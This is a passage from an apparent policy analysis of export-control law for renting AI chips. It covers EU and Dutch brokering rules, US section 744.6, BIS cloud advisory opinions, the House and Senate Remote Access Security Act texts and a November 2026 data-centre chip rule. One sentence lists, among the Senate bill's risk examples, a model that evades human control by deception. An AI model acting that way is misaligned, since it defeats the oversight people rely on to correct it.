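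The Act has a separate definition of brokering for Dutch citizens and residents who act from outside the EU. It covers arranging agreements for the purchase, sale or supply of dual-use items that are outside the EU and not destined for import into it. The items do not have to move to another country. If the reseller's Dutch director closed the deal from Kuala Lumpur, coverage would depend on whether renting out a chip is a "supply". It probably is not, because the Dutch word, *levering*, also means delivery, and the customer never takes delivery of anything. The ministry would still have a better case against the director than against colleagues in Amsterdam.

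The timing also favours the reseller. Article 6 requires notification from a broker who "proposes to provide" services, but the data centre's operator discovers the customer's purpose during the run, after the reseller has finished its work. The reseller does not automatically know what the operator knows. The work of arranging an arms deal is largely over once the parties sign, whereas a rental continues for months and the most useful information may emerge halfway through.

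The reseller would be in a worse position if it also ran a technical helpdesk and its staff worked on the weapons run. Article 3 of the Dutch Act bans technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, even if the help does not relate to a listed item, unless the minister grants an exemption. This ban, which is much stricter than the duty to notify under the EU's Article 8, would also apply to a Dutch company doing managed training for this customer.

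### What a rule on compute could borrow

Registration is probably the most useful part of the brokering rules, since no authority now has a list of the companies that resell computing power. Under the light Dutch version, a broker in dual-use goods must notify customs, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Do I need a licence to provide services for military goods*, and the Act requires this notice before the first deal. In 2003 the British government told the House of Lords that a broker could get an individual licence without registering, but had to register before using an open general licence, which covers a whole class of deals (Hansard (2003)). The British approach would suit compute quite well, because a registered reseller could make routine deals freely and apply for a licence only for large or risky ones.

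Record-keeping requirements are a modest addition. The EU Regulation requires brokers to keep records for five years showing which items they dealt with, over what period, and which countries were involved. The US State Department requires more in the annual report brokers file, including the name, nationality, location and role of everyone who took part, the value of the deal and who paid whom. Reuters had to reconstruct the links between Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex from internal contract approvals. A report like the State Department's would routinely have given a regulator much of that chain.

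A third principle is that nobody should arrange a supply that they would not be allowed to make themselves. The Common Position applies this principle by judging brokering licences against the same criteria as arms exports. The principle has little effect on rented compute in Europe yet, because European law does not forbid the owner of the chips to rent them to a Chinese chatbot company, and so does not forbid the supply that a reseller would arrange. The United States has gone further with its November 2026 rule, which applies to chips in data centres that provide significant computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries, in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The word "for" seems broad enough to include power sold through a reseller, but the rule requires a licence for the chips, not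 for the reseller's conduct.

### Longer and faster chains

Licensing each compute rental would be unworkable because rentals happen too quickly. A customer can rent chips in an afternoon, from a reseller who bought the time from another reseller, whereas arms deals take months and end with a shipment that customs officers can inspect. If another EU member state has refused a similar deal, consulting that state can take ten working days or more, and many rentals would be over by then.

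A broad definition would also apply to many people. When the State Department revised its definitions in 2013, 27 commenters raised concerns about their scope and the number of people who would have to register, according to the Federal Register's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013). A rule covering anyone who helps a foreign customer find computing power could extend to universities, software consultants and thousands of small web hosts.

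The contrast with arms is weaker for the rentals that matter most. Arms brokers also use long chains of intermediaries, with shell companies and forged papers. A 90-day lease of 1,000 chips for several million dollars is also a negotiated contract. The customer could split the lease among twenty resellers, but chips training one model need fast connections to each other, so they would normally have to be in the same building. The building's operator could see them working together, even without knowing whose model it was. A size threshold would exempt small deals and still cover a run like the one in Malaysia.

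Delay is a more serious problem with punishment after the fact. Greenhalgh brokered his deals between 2009 and 2016 and was convicted in 2026. The threat of prosecution may deter a reseller with a business to protect, but it will not interrupt a training run. To do that, the authority has to be able to contact the data centre's operator during the run, and a register of resellers would help it identify the operator.

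## When does American law forbid a person to help a foreign customer?

American law applies to the American engineer in the Malaysian deal wherever the engineer works. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a licence to help with certain weapons, with military intelligence in some countries, or with advanced chip-making in China. Almost any kind of help counts, including renting out compute. But training an ordinary chatbot for a Chinese company is not one of the listed purposes.

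### A rule about people

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* makes some activities of US persons, "wherever located", subject to the EAR. An American needs a licence to work on a foreign nerve agent using German equipment and Indian chemicals, even though nothing else involved is American.

A Chinese citizen is a US person while in California, and so is a Chinese company's branch there. An American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but any Americans who work for it or sit on its board are.

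The rule dates from 1991, when the government introduced it as part of a programme against weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). President Clinton told the agency to keep it in an executive order of 1994. Congress gave it a firmer basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the President to control US persons' activities connected with:

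- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military intelligence services.

In December 2022, Congress widened the last entry on the list to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", but the list does not include computing. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce must require licences for the listed activities, except where another department already regulates them.

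### What counts as support

The definition of "support" has four parts, which appear in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online edition of the regulation:

- sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will be used for a listed purpose;
- transferring such an item within a foreign country, with the same knowledge;
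- facilitating either of these;
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed purpose.

The first two clauses cover foreign-made items because other parts of the EAR already cover American ones. The third covers middlemen who help move the foreign-made items. The fourth matters most for rented compute because it doesn't require an item. BIS's examples include storing, using, selling, lending, servicing, financing and negotiating.

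Under section 744.6, it hardly matters whether bare rental is "technical assistance", which is the difficult question in EU law. Renting out a cluster is performing a contract and a service, even if the provider gives no expert help. The section also covers an American reseller who arranges the rental and an American bank that finances the servers, whereas the EU's brokering rules exempt financial services. One clause of the section therefore covers most of what the EU divides between Articles 6 and 8, and that clause does not depend on a control list.

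The fourth clause also requires less certainty that the help will have an effect. The first two apply only if the person knows that the item *will* be used for a listed purpose, while the fourth applies if the person knows that the work *may* assist one. An American who tunes a training run for a known missile institute therefore cannot argue in defense that the model might turn out to be useless. The person must still know the relevant facts, and a vague suspicion that a customer might have military connections is probably not enough.

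Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from wilful avoidance of facts. A provider that ignores obvious warning signs could therefore be found to have knowledge. But the weapons clauses impose no general duty to investigate customers. Only the later provisions on chip-making expressly call for US persons to carry out due diligence, for example by checking public information, market data and the customer's statements about end use.

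BIS can also inform a US person that an activity requires a licence, after which the person can no longer argue that they didn't know. It can do this when the activity "could involve" support for a listed purpose, which is a much lower standard than knowledge. BIS can give notice individually or in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. An official can also give individual notice by telephone if written notice follows within two working days.

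This power suits a training run better than the EU procedure, under which a provider notifies the authority and may wait weeks for a decision. If American intelligence learned on day 60 of a 90-day run that the customer was designing missiles, BIS could call an American provider the same day, and the provider would need a licence to continue. BIS would still have to find out about the run, and it could use the power only against US persons.

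BIS is unlikely to grant a licence for serious help with a training run, so the licence requirement is close to a ban. It denies applications to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological programmes if the help would make a "material contribution", and it applies a presumption of denial to support for military intelligence.

### How the list of activities grew

The original activities were **nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons**. The countries covered depend on the activity. The clause on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, while the nuclear clause applies everywhere except in listed countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) shows that the section's rule on exports for nuclear weapons then named a group of target countries instead of exempt ones.

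The missile clause still depends on a list of target countries, and it covers many drones. A rule of 10 July 2026, described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), removed the United Arab Emirates from that list. Americans can now support Emirati drone programmes without a licence under section 744.6, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. The requirement ended because BIS changed its view of the country, not because the engineering work had changed.

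BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) then added **military intelligence**. The clause now applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and to countries that the United States embargoes or regards as supporters of terrorism. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* (2024) notes that the 2021 changes also spelled out the scope of "support".

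A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation within the armed services or national guard. This excludes civilian spy agencies and most of the army. Section 744.6 does not obviously require a licence for an American to train a model that plans the Chinese army's supply routes, though the American may need permission from another department.

**Advanced chip-making in China** came under these restrictions in October 2022, when BIS introduced its controls on advanced chips. Congress had not listed chip-making among the restricted activities of US persons, so BIS used its power to inform. It notified all US persons at once that certain work for advanced chip plants in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a licence.

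The notice covers shipping foreign-made items to such plants, facilitating the shipments, and servicing the items. For most items, the person needs a licence only if they know that the plant makes advanced chips and belongs to a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. For specialised chip-making equipment, materials, software and technology, the person also needs a licence if they know that such a company's plant makes chips but not whether the chips are advanced. Shipments of some of this equipment need a licence whatever the end use. None of these rules requires the person to know of a weapons project.

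Clerical work is exempt. BIS later also exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a company from a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. An American working for a Dutch equipment maker can therefore do work that an American working for a Malaysian one cannot.

The 2022 notice is probably the best American precedent for a control on compute services. In it, BIS extended a rule about weapons to a whole commercial industry, on the ground that the industry's products could contribute to weapons. BIS could publish a similar notice about large training runs for Chinese companies. If it also copied the exemption for employees, the American engineer in Malaysia would need a licence, but not after moving to a Dutch data-centre company.

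### The unfinished extension to armies and police

In July 2024, BIS (2024) announced two proposals that would have made the list of purposes much longer. The larger one would have replaced the clause on military intelligence with three others. US persons would have needed a licence to support:

- the armed forces of D:5 countries and Macau, including mercenaries and paramilitaries;
- the development, production or upkeep of certain military items, and of other items that the person knows are for those forces;
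- the intelligence services of 45 countries, civilian as well as military, and private organisations that do their work.

The companion proposal, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), dealt with foreign security end users, such as police forces.

One of BIS's examples comes close to cloud computing. A US person would have needed a licence to give an intelligence service information-technology help with "ordinary business activities". An American cloud company that hosted email for Vietnam's civilian intelligence service would fit that description, even if the service never used the company's servers for spying. Another example was helping an electronics company develop chips that a target country's armed forces had ordered.

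BIS also proposed that the definition of support exclude some activities, including translation, office services, legal advice and work with published information. It expected the changes to bring in 150 more submissions, which suggests it had in mind dealings with identifiable government customers rather than ordinary cloud business with Chinese companies.

The comment period ended on 27 September 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 17 comments on the companion proposal. Neither proposal appears to have become law. In August 2026 the eCFR text, last amended in January 2025, still contained the old clause on military intelligence. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the US-person rules among the main changes in the November 2026 rule. In that rule, BIS used section number 744.24 for its control on chips in data centres, although the 2024 proposal had reserved that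 number for intelligence services.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, BIS applied these provisions to AI training for the first time in any detail, in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It had "determined", it wrote, that access to advanced chips for training AI models has the potential to enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It then described three activities that "may trigger" a licence requirement:

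- A company exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to someone such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for parties with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau.
- Someone makes an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- A US person gives support or performs a service, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

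Taken alone, the third would cover the American engineer in the chatbot variant, who knows that the customer has its headquarters in China and that tuning the run assists its training. But under a condition BIS placed on all three, the engineer must also know that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives the same interpretation.

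The condition is slightly narrower than section 744.6, which requires only knowledge that a service "may assist" a listed purpose. A policy statement cannot amend a regulation, so a provider should not rely on the difference.

Lawyers described the statement's effect differently. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* says that BIS "clarifies" when existing controls may apply. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that BIS gave notice of a risk and imposed a knowledge requirement, which sounds more like new law. Reed Smith's description seems better. BIS cited existing sections and wrote that activities "may" need a licence, whereas in the chip-making provisions it wrote that it was "hereby informing" US persons that their activities did need one. BIS must also inform people by individual notice or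 in the Federal Register, so a statement on its website doesn't qualify.

The statement still made it hard for a provider to claim that it had never thought of a connection between AI training and weapons. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* points out that BIS also named foreign IaaS providers, while its earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American ones.

The second activity may matter most to those foreign providers. An in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so one can occur even if the chips stay in the same rack. Suppose a Malaysian operator moves 1,000 chips subject to American export controls from a local bank's work to a Chinese missile project. BIS could argue that the end use has changed and that the operator needs a licence, even if it employs no Americans. But BIS wrote of use "by the transferee", which fits handing over chips better than renting them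 out. It had also told companies in earlier advisory opinions that cloud computing was a service outside the EAR, and the statement did not clearly resolve this.

Foreign providers had a more immediate reason for caution, because BIS warned that it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

### Was section 744.6 the only route to cloud services?

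Two years before the statement, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that section 744.6, which contains the rules on US persons, was the only existing provision of the EAR that could cover cloud services. CSET worked on the issue with another Washington research institute, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). BIS treated providing computing capacity as a service, and the customer as the exporter of anything that crossed a border. Controls on items, end uses and end users could not cover that service because they applied only to goods, software or technology.

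CSET did not recommend using them to cut off Chinese customers, at least at that stage. It thought such a control would be impractical and might have adverse consequences.

The argument was correct about the service itself, but it gave too little weight to the chips used to provide it. BIS can make the supply of chips depend on what the data centre will do with them. It began doing this with the first activity in the May 2025 statement and went much further in November 2026. This approach can bind a Malaysian company with no American staff, which section 744.6 cannot do.

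**Foreign providers** are the most obvious limit. Of the companies in the deals described earlier, Oracle is a US person, but Nscale and Megaspeed are not. CSET expected that a broad control would lead foreign cloud companies to remove Americans from their China sales teams. They could easily do the same with engineers. An American company could also contract through a foreign subsidiary and keep its American staff out of the deal, though this is harder if the people who run the clusters are in the United States.

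The rule can cover foreign-owned providers in the United States. In CSET's example, a data centre that Alibaba owned in Virginia would be a US person because of its location. CSET also claimed that no other country had an equivalent of these controls, which would make a common approach difficult. That claim is somewhat too strong, since Germany's rules on technical assistance apply to German citizens abroad, although they cover only technical help and not every kind of contract or service.

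The law's knowledge requirement limits its reach even over American providers. They did not have to collect information about where their customers were or which chips those customers used, so CSET thought BIS could usually act only if it discovered afterwards that a provider had knowingly given prohibited help. An identity check would help enforce a rule about Chinese customers more than a rule about weapons, because a customer that wants a model for nerve agents can describe it as a model for pesticides.

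The third limit is **the statute**. CSET suggested extending section 744.6 to cover support for the development, production or operation of "any item" in or by China, if the support involved an advanced chip. Under that wording, the engineer would need a licence even for the chatbot. CSET wrote that BIS "arguably" had the authority to do this, and that the December 2022 amendment had strengthened that authority.

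This seems optimistic, because Congress listed weapons and "specific" foreign services, and a commercial AI company is neither. BIS would have to argue that work for any Chinese AI company could end up helping the Chinese military, because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. BIS took a comparable step for chip plants in 2022. Such a rule would be hard for a company to challenge, because the Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to invite comments and from most ordinary court review.

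BIS could therefore probably sustain a broad rule in practice, even though the rule's basis in the statute's text is weak. But a foreign government that wanted to copy the rule would need a clearer legal basis. Congress could provide one by adding computing services to the list of activities, or by giving BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, as in the Remote Access Security Act.

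### What the engineer may do

In the chatbot variant, the engineer needs no licence under section 744.6. This is true even though the customer has its headquarters in China and exporting an H100 there requires a licence. The engineer would still need no licence if the customer were on the Entity List, because that list restricts the supply of items, not services.

In the weapons variant, whether the law forbids the engineer's help depends on the kind of project and what the engineer knows. The table covers cases where the engineer knows the model's purpose and no other department's rules apply.

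| Purpose of the model | Section 744.6 today | Under the July 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial chatbot | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles | Licence required | Licence required |
| Image analysis for Chinese military intelligence | Licence required | Licence required |
| Image analysis for a Chinese civilian intelligence service | No licence | Licence required |
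| Supply planning for the Chinese army | No licence | Licence required |

Other departments' rules often apply. The State Department regulates help with conventional weapons, such as tanks, as a defence service, and the Energy Department regulates some nuclear assistance. If either department requires a licence, BIS does not require a second one.

Suppose the operator discovers on day 60 that the customer wants the model for a nerve agent. If the manager tells the engineer, the engineer must stop, since BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence. Briefing a replacement would also be risky, because it might itself assist the project. But a Malaysian colleague could take over that afternoon, and the run could still finish on day 90.

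If the manager says nothing and the engineer sees no warning signs, nobody has broken section 744.6, because the manager, who knows the purpose, is not a US person, and the engineer, who is a US person, does not know it.

If an American company operates the data centre directly, renting out the chips becomes forbidden support once the company knows the purpose, even if no engineer touches the customer's code. The company would then have to cut the customer off, whereas the American engineer in the original deal can only withdraw from the work.

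## Why was renting chips not an export under American law?

Renting out chips was not an export because BIS treated computing power as a service, and a provider that sends its customer no goods, software or technology exports nothing. BIS took this position in a 2009 letter to one company and built on it in letters in 2011 and 2014. None of the letters concerned AI. Congress has since considered a bill that would give BIS power over remote access.

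### The 2009 opinion

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the EAR apply to its business. In October 2008 an unnamed cloud provider sent BIS five questions (Nixon Peabody 2011). Its customers stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on its machines, and the provider could not see what they ran.

In its reply, BIS (2009) wrote that the EAR did not cover the service because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Software that the customer downloads to connect can still be an export, unless it is publicly available. Unpublished manuals and instruction on how to use the service count as technology under the EAR, so sending a customer the manual for a cluster could be an export even though providing the computing is not.

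The company also asked who exports the results. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who has authority to send an item abroad because they benefit most from the deal or are one of its main parties. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from the results, but a customer abroad cannot be the exporter. The provider is in the United States but is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the customer's agent. By this reasoning, if a company in Shanghai trains a model on rented chips in Virginia, the finished weights normally have no exporter.

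Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS made one exception, for section 744.6. A provider that knew its service would "directly assist" work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons could need a licence, even if it exported nothing. A provider that knew of a missile project had to consider the user's location, but still did not have to ask about nationality. BIS has since replaced "directly assist" with the looser "may assist".

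BIS already had a rule on remote use in 2009, though it applied to exported computers. License Exception APP let companies export some computers without an individual licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, "either physically or computationally". The provider argued that in a cloud it could not tell which machine a customer was using. BIS accepted this and waived the condition for cases where a customer may use several systems at once and nobody can distinguish access to one from access to another.

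That reason for the waiver does not fit a typical lease of AI chips. In the Malaysian deal, for example, the operator sets aside 1,000 specific chips for 90 days and knows which ones the customer is using. The condition is also a useful precedent, because it let BIS restrict who used a computer over a network by restricting the computer's export.

The opinion was narrower than its later reputation suggests. BIS accepted the company's description of computing capacity as a service "based on the information you provided", and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Managed training involves different facts, since the provider's staff can see and work on the customer's code.

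### Administrators and online software

The 2011 opinion concerned the provider's own employees. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Cloud companies employ foreign administrators who may be able to see customers' files, and Nixon Peabody reports that a provider asked whether it needed licences for them. BIS said it did not, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), reported that BIS was still the only major American export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing.

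Nixon Peabody observed that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the customer and covered few situations. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the 2009 reasoning "a bit at odds" with normal ideas about exporting. The criticism seems fair for foreign customers, because BIS has few ways to enforce the rules if the only party responsible for an export has no staff or property in the United States.

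BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from hardware to software. A company wanted to let customers use applications on its servers without downloading them. It asked whether certain foreign governments would need a licence to use restricted encryption software this way. BIS replied that no software is exported when the user sends in data and gets processed data back, so there was no basis for requiring a licence. It added that there might be an export of technology.

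The opinion also covered servers abroad. A company could export the encryption software to a non-government firm in most countries, and that firm could then offer it online. If a foreign government used the software online, no re-export took place. This closely resembles the Malaysian deal, with software in place of chips. In both cases, an item goes lawfully to one party, and another party that might need a licence to receive it uses it over a network.

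### What BIS said in October 2023

One commenter raised the gap when BIS asked for comments on its first controls on AI chips. The commenter wrote that Chinese customers could get around the supercomputer controls by moving their work to rented machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The comment cited the 2009 and 2011 opinions, noted that section 744.6 had a provision on chip-making but no parallel one on supercomputing, and asked BIS to clarify its intentions.

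BIS (2023) replied that it was "also concerned" and was still evaluating a regulatory response. It did not withdraw or defend the opinions. The same rule also cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS responded to the purchases by requiring licences to send chips to most of the world when the recipient was headquartered in China, and it asked cloud providers for advice about the rentals.

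CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* again advised against controls on rentals to Chinese customers, arguing that the new headquarters rule already covered the most worrying case, a Chinese cloud company with its own data centres abroad. That argument is weaker now, because Chinese companies rent on a large scale from non-Chinese providers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies may have remote access to computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that this would increase China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals.

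### Does BIS need a new law?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and over the listed activities of US persons. A rental to an ordinary Chinese AI company does not obviously fall under either power. Senate sponsors made this argument for new legislation in December 2025. Senator Dave McCormick's office wrote in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access".

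The argument that existing law is enough rests mostly on what the government has done. The most ambitious version of that argument would treat a rental as an in-country transfer. In 2023, BIS took a broad view of such transfers when it told a company asking about repairs that anyone who receives a machine to repair, store or even destroy it is using it for a new purpose, which makes the handover a transfer. A customer that trains a model on a rented chip for 90 days seems to be using the chip at least as much as a warehouse uses a machine it stores.

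But in the same answer BIS said there is no transfer if the repairer comes to the owner's site and the owner keeps "possession and control" of the machine. A remote customer resembles that visiting repairer, because the data centre still holds the chips and can shut off access. The comparison isn't perfect, because the customer decides what the chips compute. Still, BIS would have some difficulty explaining why a remote customer takes control away from the owner when a visiting repairer does not.

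A safer argument starts from BIS's power over the supply of chips, which it used in section 744.24 to restrict rentals indirectly. The old condition on access to exported computers worked similarly. Even so, the November 2026 rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls some of them "contestable".

In 2026 the government went further with AI models. The Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS notes that the letter relied on the controls on military intelligence and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. Anthropic shut off access to both models, although customers normally use such models without receiving the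 weights. If the letter did cover that kind of use, it is hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion. IAPS considers it unclear whether current law allows such a control, and Anthropic's compliance does not show that it does.

The government also has powers outside the 2018 Act. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Tim Fist, then at the Center for a New American Security, traces the proposal to two executive orders, one on malicious cyber activity and one on AI, in an analysis included in Welch (2024), *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* The department could also have ordered providers to restrict service to particular customers, or to a whole country, because of malicious cyber activity. This suggests that the government can regulate American cloud services for some purposes without a new export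 law, though not necessarily through the EAR.

Sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President very broad powers over dealings with foreigners. Commenters on the 2022 chip rule argued that BIS must define "facilitating" a forbidden activity more narrowly than the Treasury does, since the EAR now rest on a different statute. BIS replied that it had used the term since the early 1990s and that other agencies' interpretations did not apply to it. This reasonably defended its definition but did not answer the argument about the statute.

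IAPS says the proposed legislation would "clarify" BIS's authority, which implies that some authority may already exist. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that it would "expand" that authority. "Expand" seems more accurate for rentals that require no new delivery or transfer of chips, though existing law probably allows BIS to restrict future deliveries according to who will use the chips.

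### The House and Senate versions

The Remote Access Security Act has two considerably different versions. The House of Representatives passed H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after its Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both careless and deliberate access, though the House added that this does not lower the standard for proving a defendant's state of mind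 in criminal cases.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced S. 3519 in December 2025. Under their text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the item must be on the Commerce Control List, the American list of controlled dual-use items. The customer must be a "foreign person of concern" and must connect from outside the United States. This term covers:

- the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including those of Hong Kong and Macau;
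- companies in those places, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent there;
- anyone else subject to those governments' jurisdiction.

ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would therefore qualify. The customer must also use a "cloud infrastructure service", which the senators define as IaaS in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's sense of the term.

The Senate test for risk is stricter too. The Secretary must determine that the use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk through software. Examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to acquire, automates cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. The list is not exhaustive, but an ordinary chatbot fits none of the examples. Under the House text, the Secretary could argue that large training runs by Chinese companies *could* pose a risk, whatever the model is for. The Senate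 text would also end BIS's power over remote access after ten years, while the House text set no time limit.

Even a cosponsor has mixed up the two versions. During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner told colleagues that the bill covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That describes the Senate text, but the House text covers any foreign person.

The table shows which uses BIS could control under each version, assuming the Secretary has made the necessary finding about risk and the chips are on the American list.

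| Remote use | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | Covered | Covered |
| German company with no Chinese parent rents the same chips | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese company trains a model on a managed platform | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Chinese company uses an American AI model online | Probably covered | Not covered |

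### Too narrow or too broad?

IAPS's main criticism of the Senate text concerns managed platforms. The text covers a customer that rents bare machines, but probably not one that trains the same model on a platform where the provider supplies the operating system and tools. IAPS recommends adding platform services, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model. This amendment would be sensible, because a provider could otherwise avoid the law by adding services to the rental. European law has nearly the opposite gap, since Article 8 of the EU Regulation can cover managed training but probably not bare rental.

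The Malaysian deal would probably still fall within the Senate definition despite the engineer's involvement, since the customer runs its own software on rented machines. A contract might fall outside the definition if the customer only uploaded its data, chose some settings on a web page and later collected the weights, because the service would then look more like a platform.

IAPS would keep the Senate version's limit to listed items. It warns that a law covering all online software could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary services. The House version appears to cover such software, and therefore access to American AI models. IAPS does not rule out a broader law, but it wants Congress to set explicit limits on any such power.

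Much of the industry's criticism predates the Act and responds to the October 2023 rule. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued that overlapping regulations would hurt American firms abroad without clearly adding to security. BSA, another software industry group, reminded BIS of the agency's historical position that a cloud service is not an export, and asked for early consultation because companies make commercial commitments months or years ahead. Latham & Watkins expects the Act itself to substantially increase the compliance burden for companies that operate on the cloud. Much would depend on the regulations, because neither version of the Act specifies which rentals need a licence.

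The Senate sponsors made some allowance for these concerns. Their bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any planned rule would affect American cloud companies' competitiveness. Within a year of enactment, the department would also have to hold a public discussion with industry and then report on privacy, compliance costs and the speed of licensing.

The Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In March the House bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the Senate version. In June the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for both bills in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress passes neither before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

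### What the Act would add to controls on chips

The Act's clearest addition is power over chips in the United States. If an American cloud company buys H100s from an American supplier and installs them in Virginia, there is no export, re-export or in-country transfer, since the last term applies only within a foreign country. When a company in Shanghai rents those chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no delivery abroad to license. BIS described its November 2026 rule as aimed at data centres in third countries. Either version of the Act would let BIS require a licence for access to the chips in Virginia.

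The Act would also reach foreign providers that have no American staff, because it would depend on American jurisdiction over the chip. Section 744.6 depends instead on the provider or its employees being US persons. Under the Act, a Malaysian company would need a licence to provide access to an H100 if BIS wrote a rule requiring one. The Act would not cover chips outside American jurisdiction.

BIS could also license the rental separately from the hardware. In the Malaysian deal, it could allow the chatbot run on condition that the customer used no more than 1,000 chips, and revoke the licence if the operator reported on day 60 that the customer was designing weapons. The operator could keep its chips and rent them to someone else. BIS would not have to argue that chips still in the operator's racks had been transferred to the customer.

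## What does the American rule of November 2026 control, and is it a control on services?

The rule of 19 November 2026 controls chips rather than services, but whether a licence is needed depends on what the chips are used for. A supplier needs one to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips needs one before it starts serving such customers. Nobody needs a licence for the rental contract itself. For a Malaysian operator, the effect is almost the same as if the rental were controlled, but the difference is large for chips in the United States or for a slightly smaller cluster.

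The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 132-page rule took effect without prior public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "AI", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100.

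### What needs a licence

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that:

- the chips are for use in a data centre, in whatever country;
- the data centre will provide "direct or indirect access" to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power;
- this computing power is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

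The control also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology.

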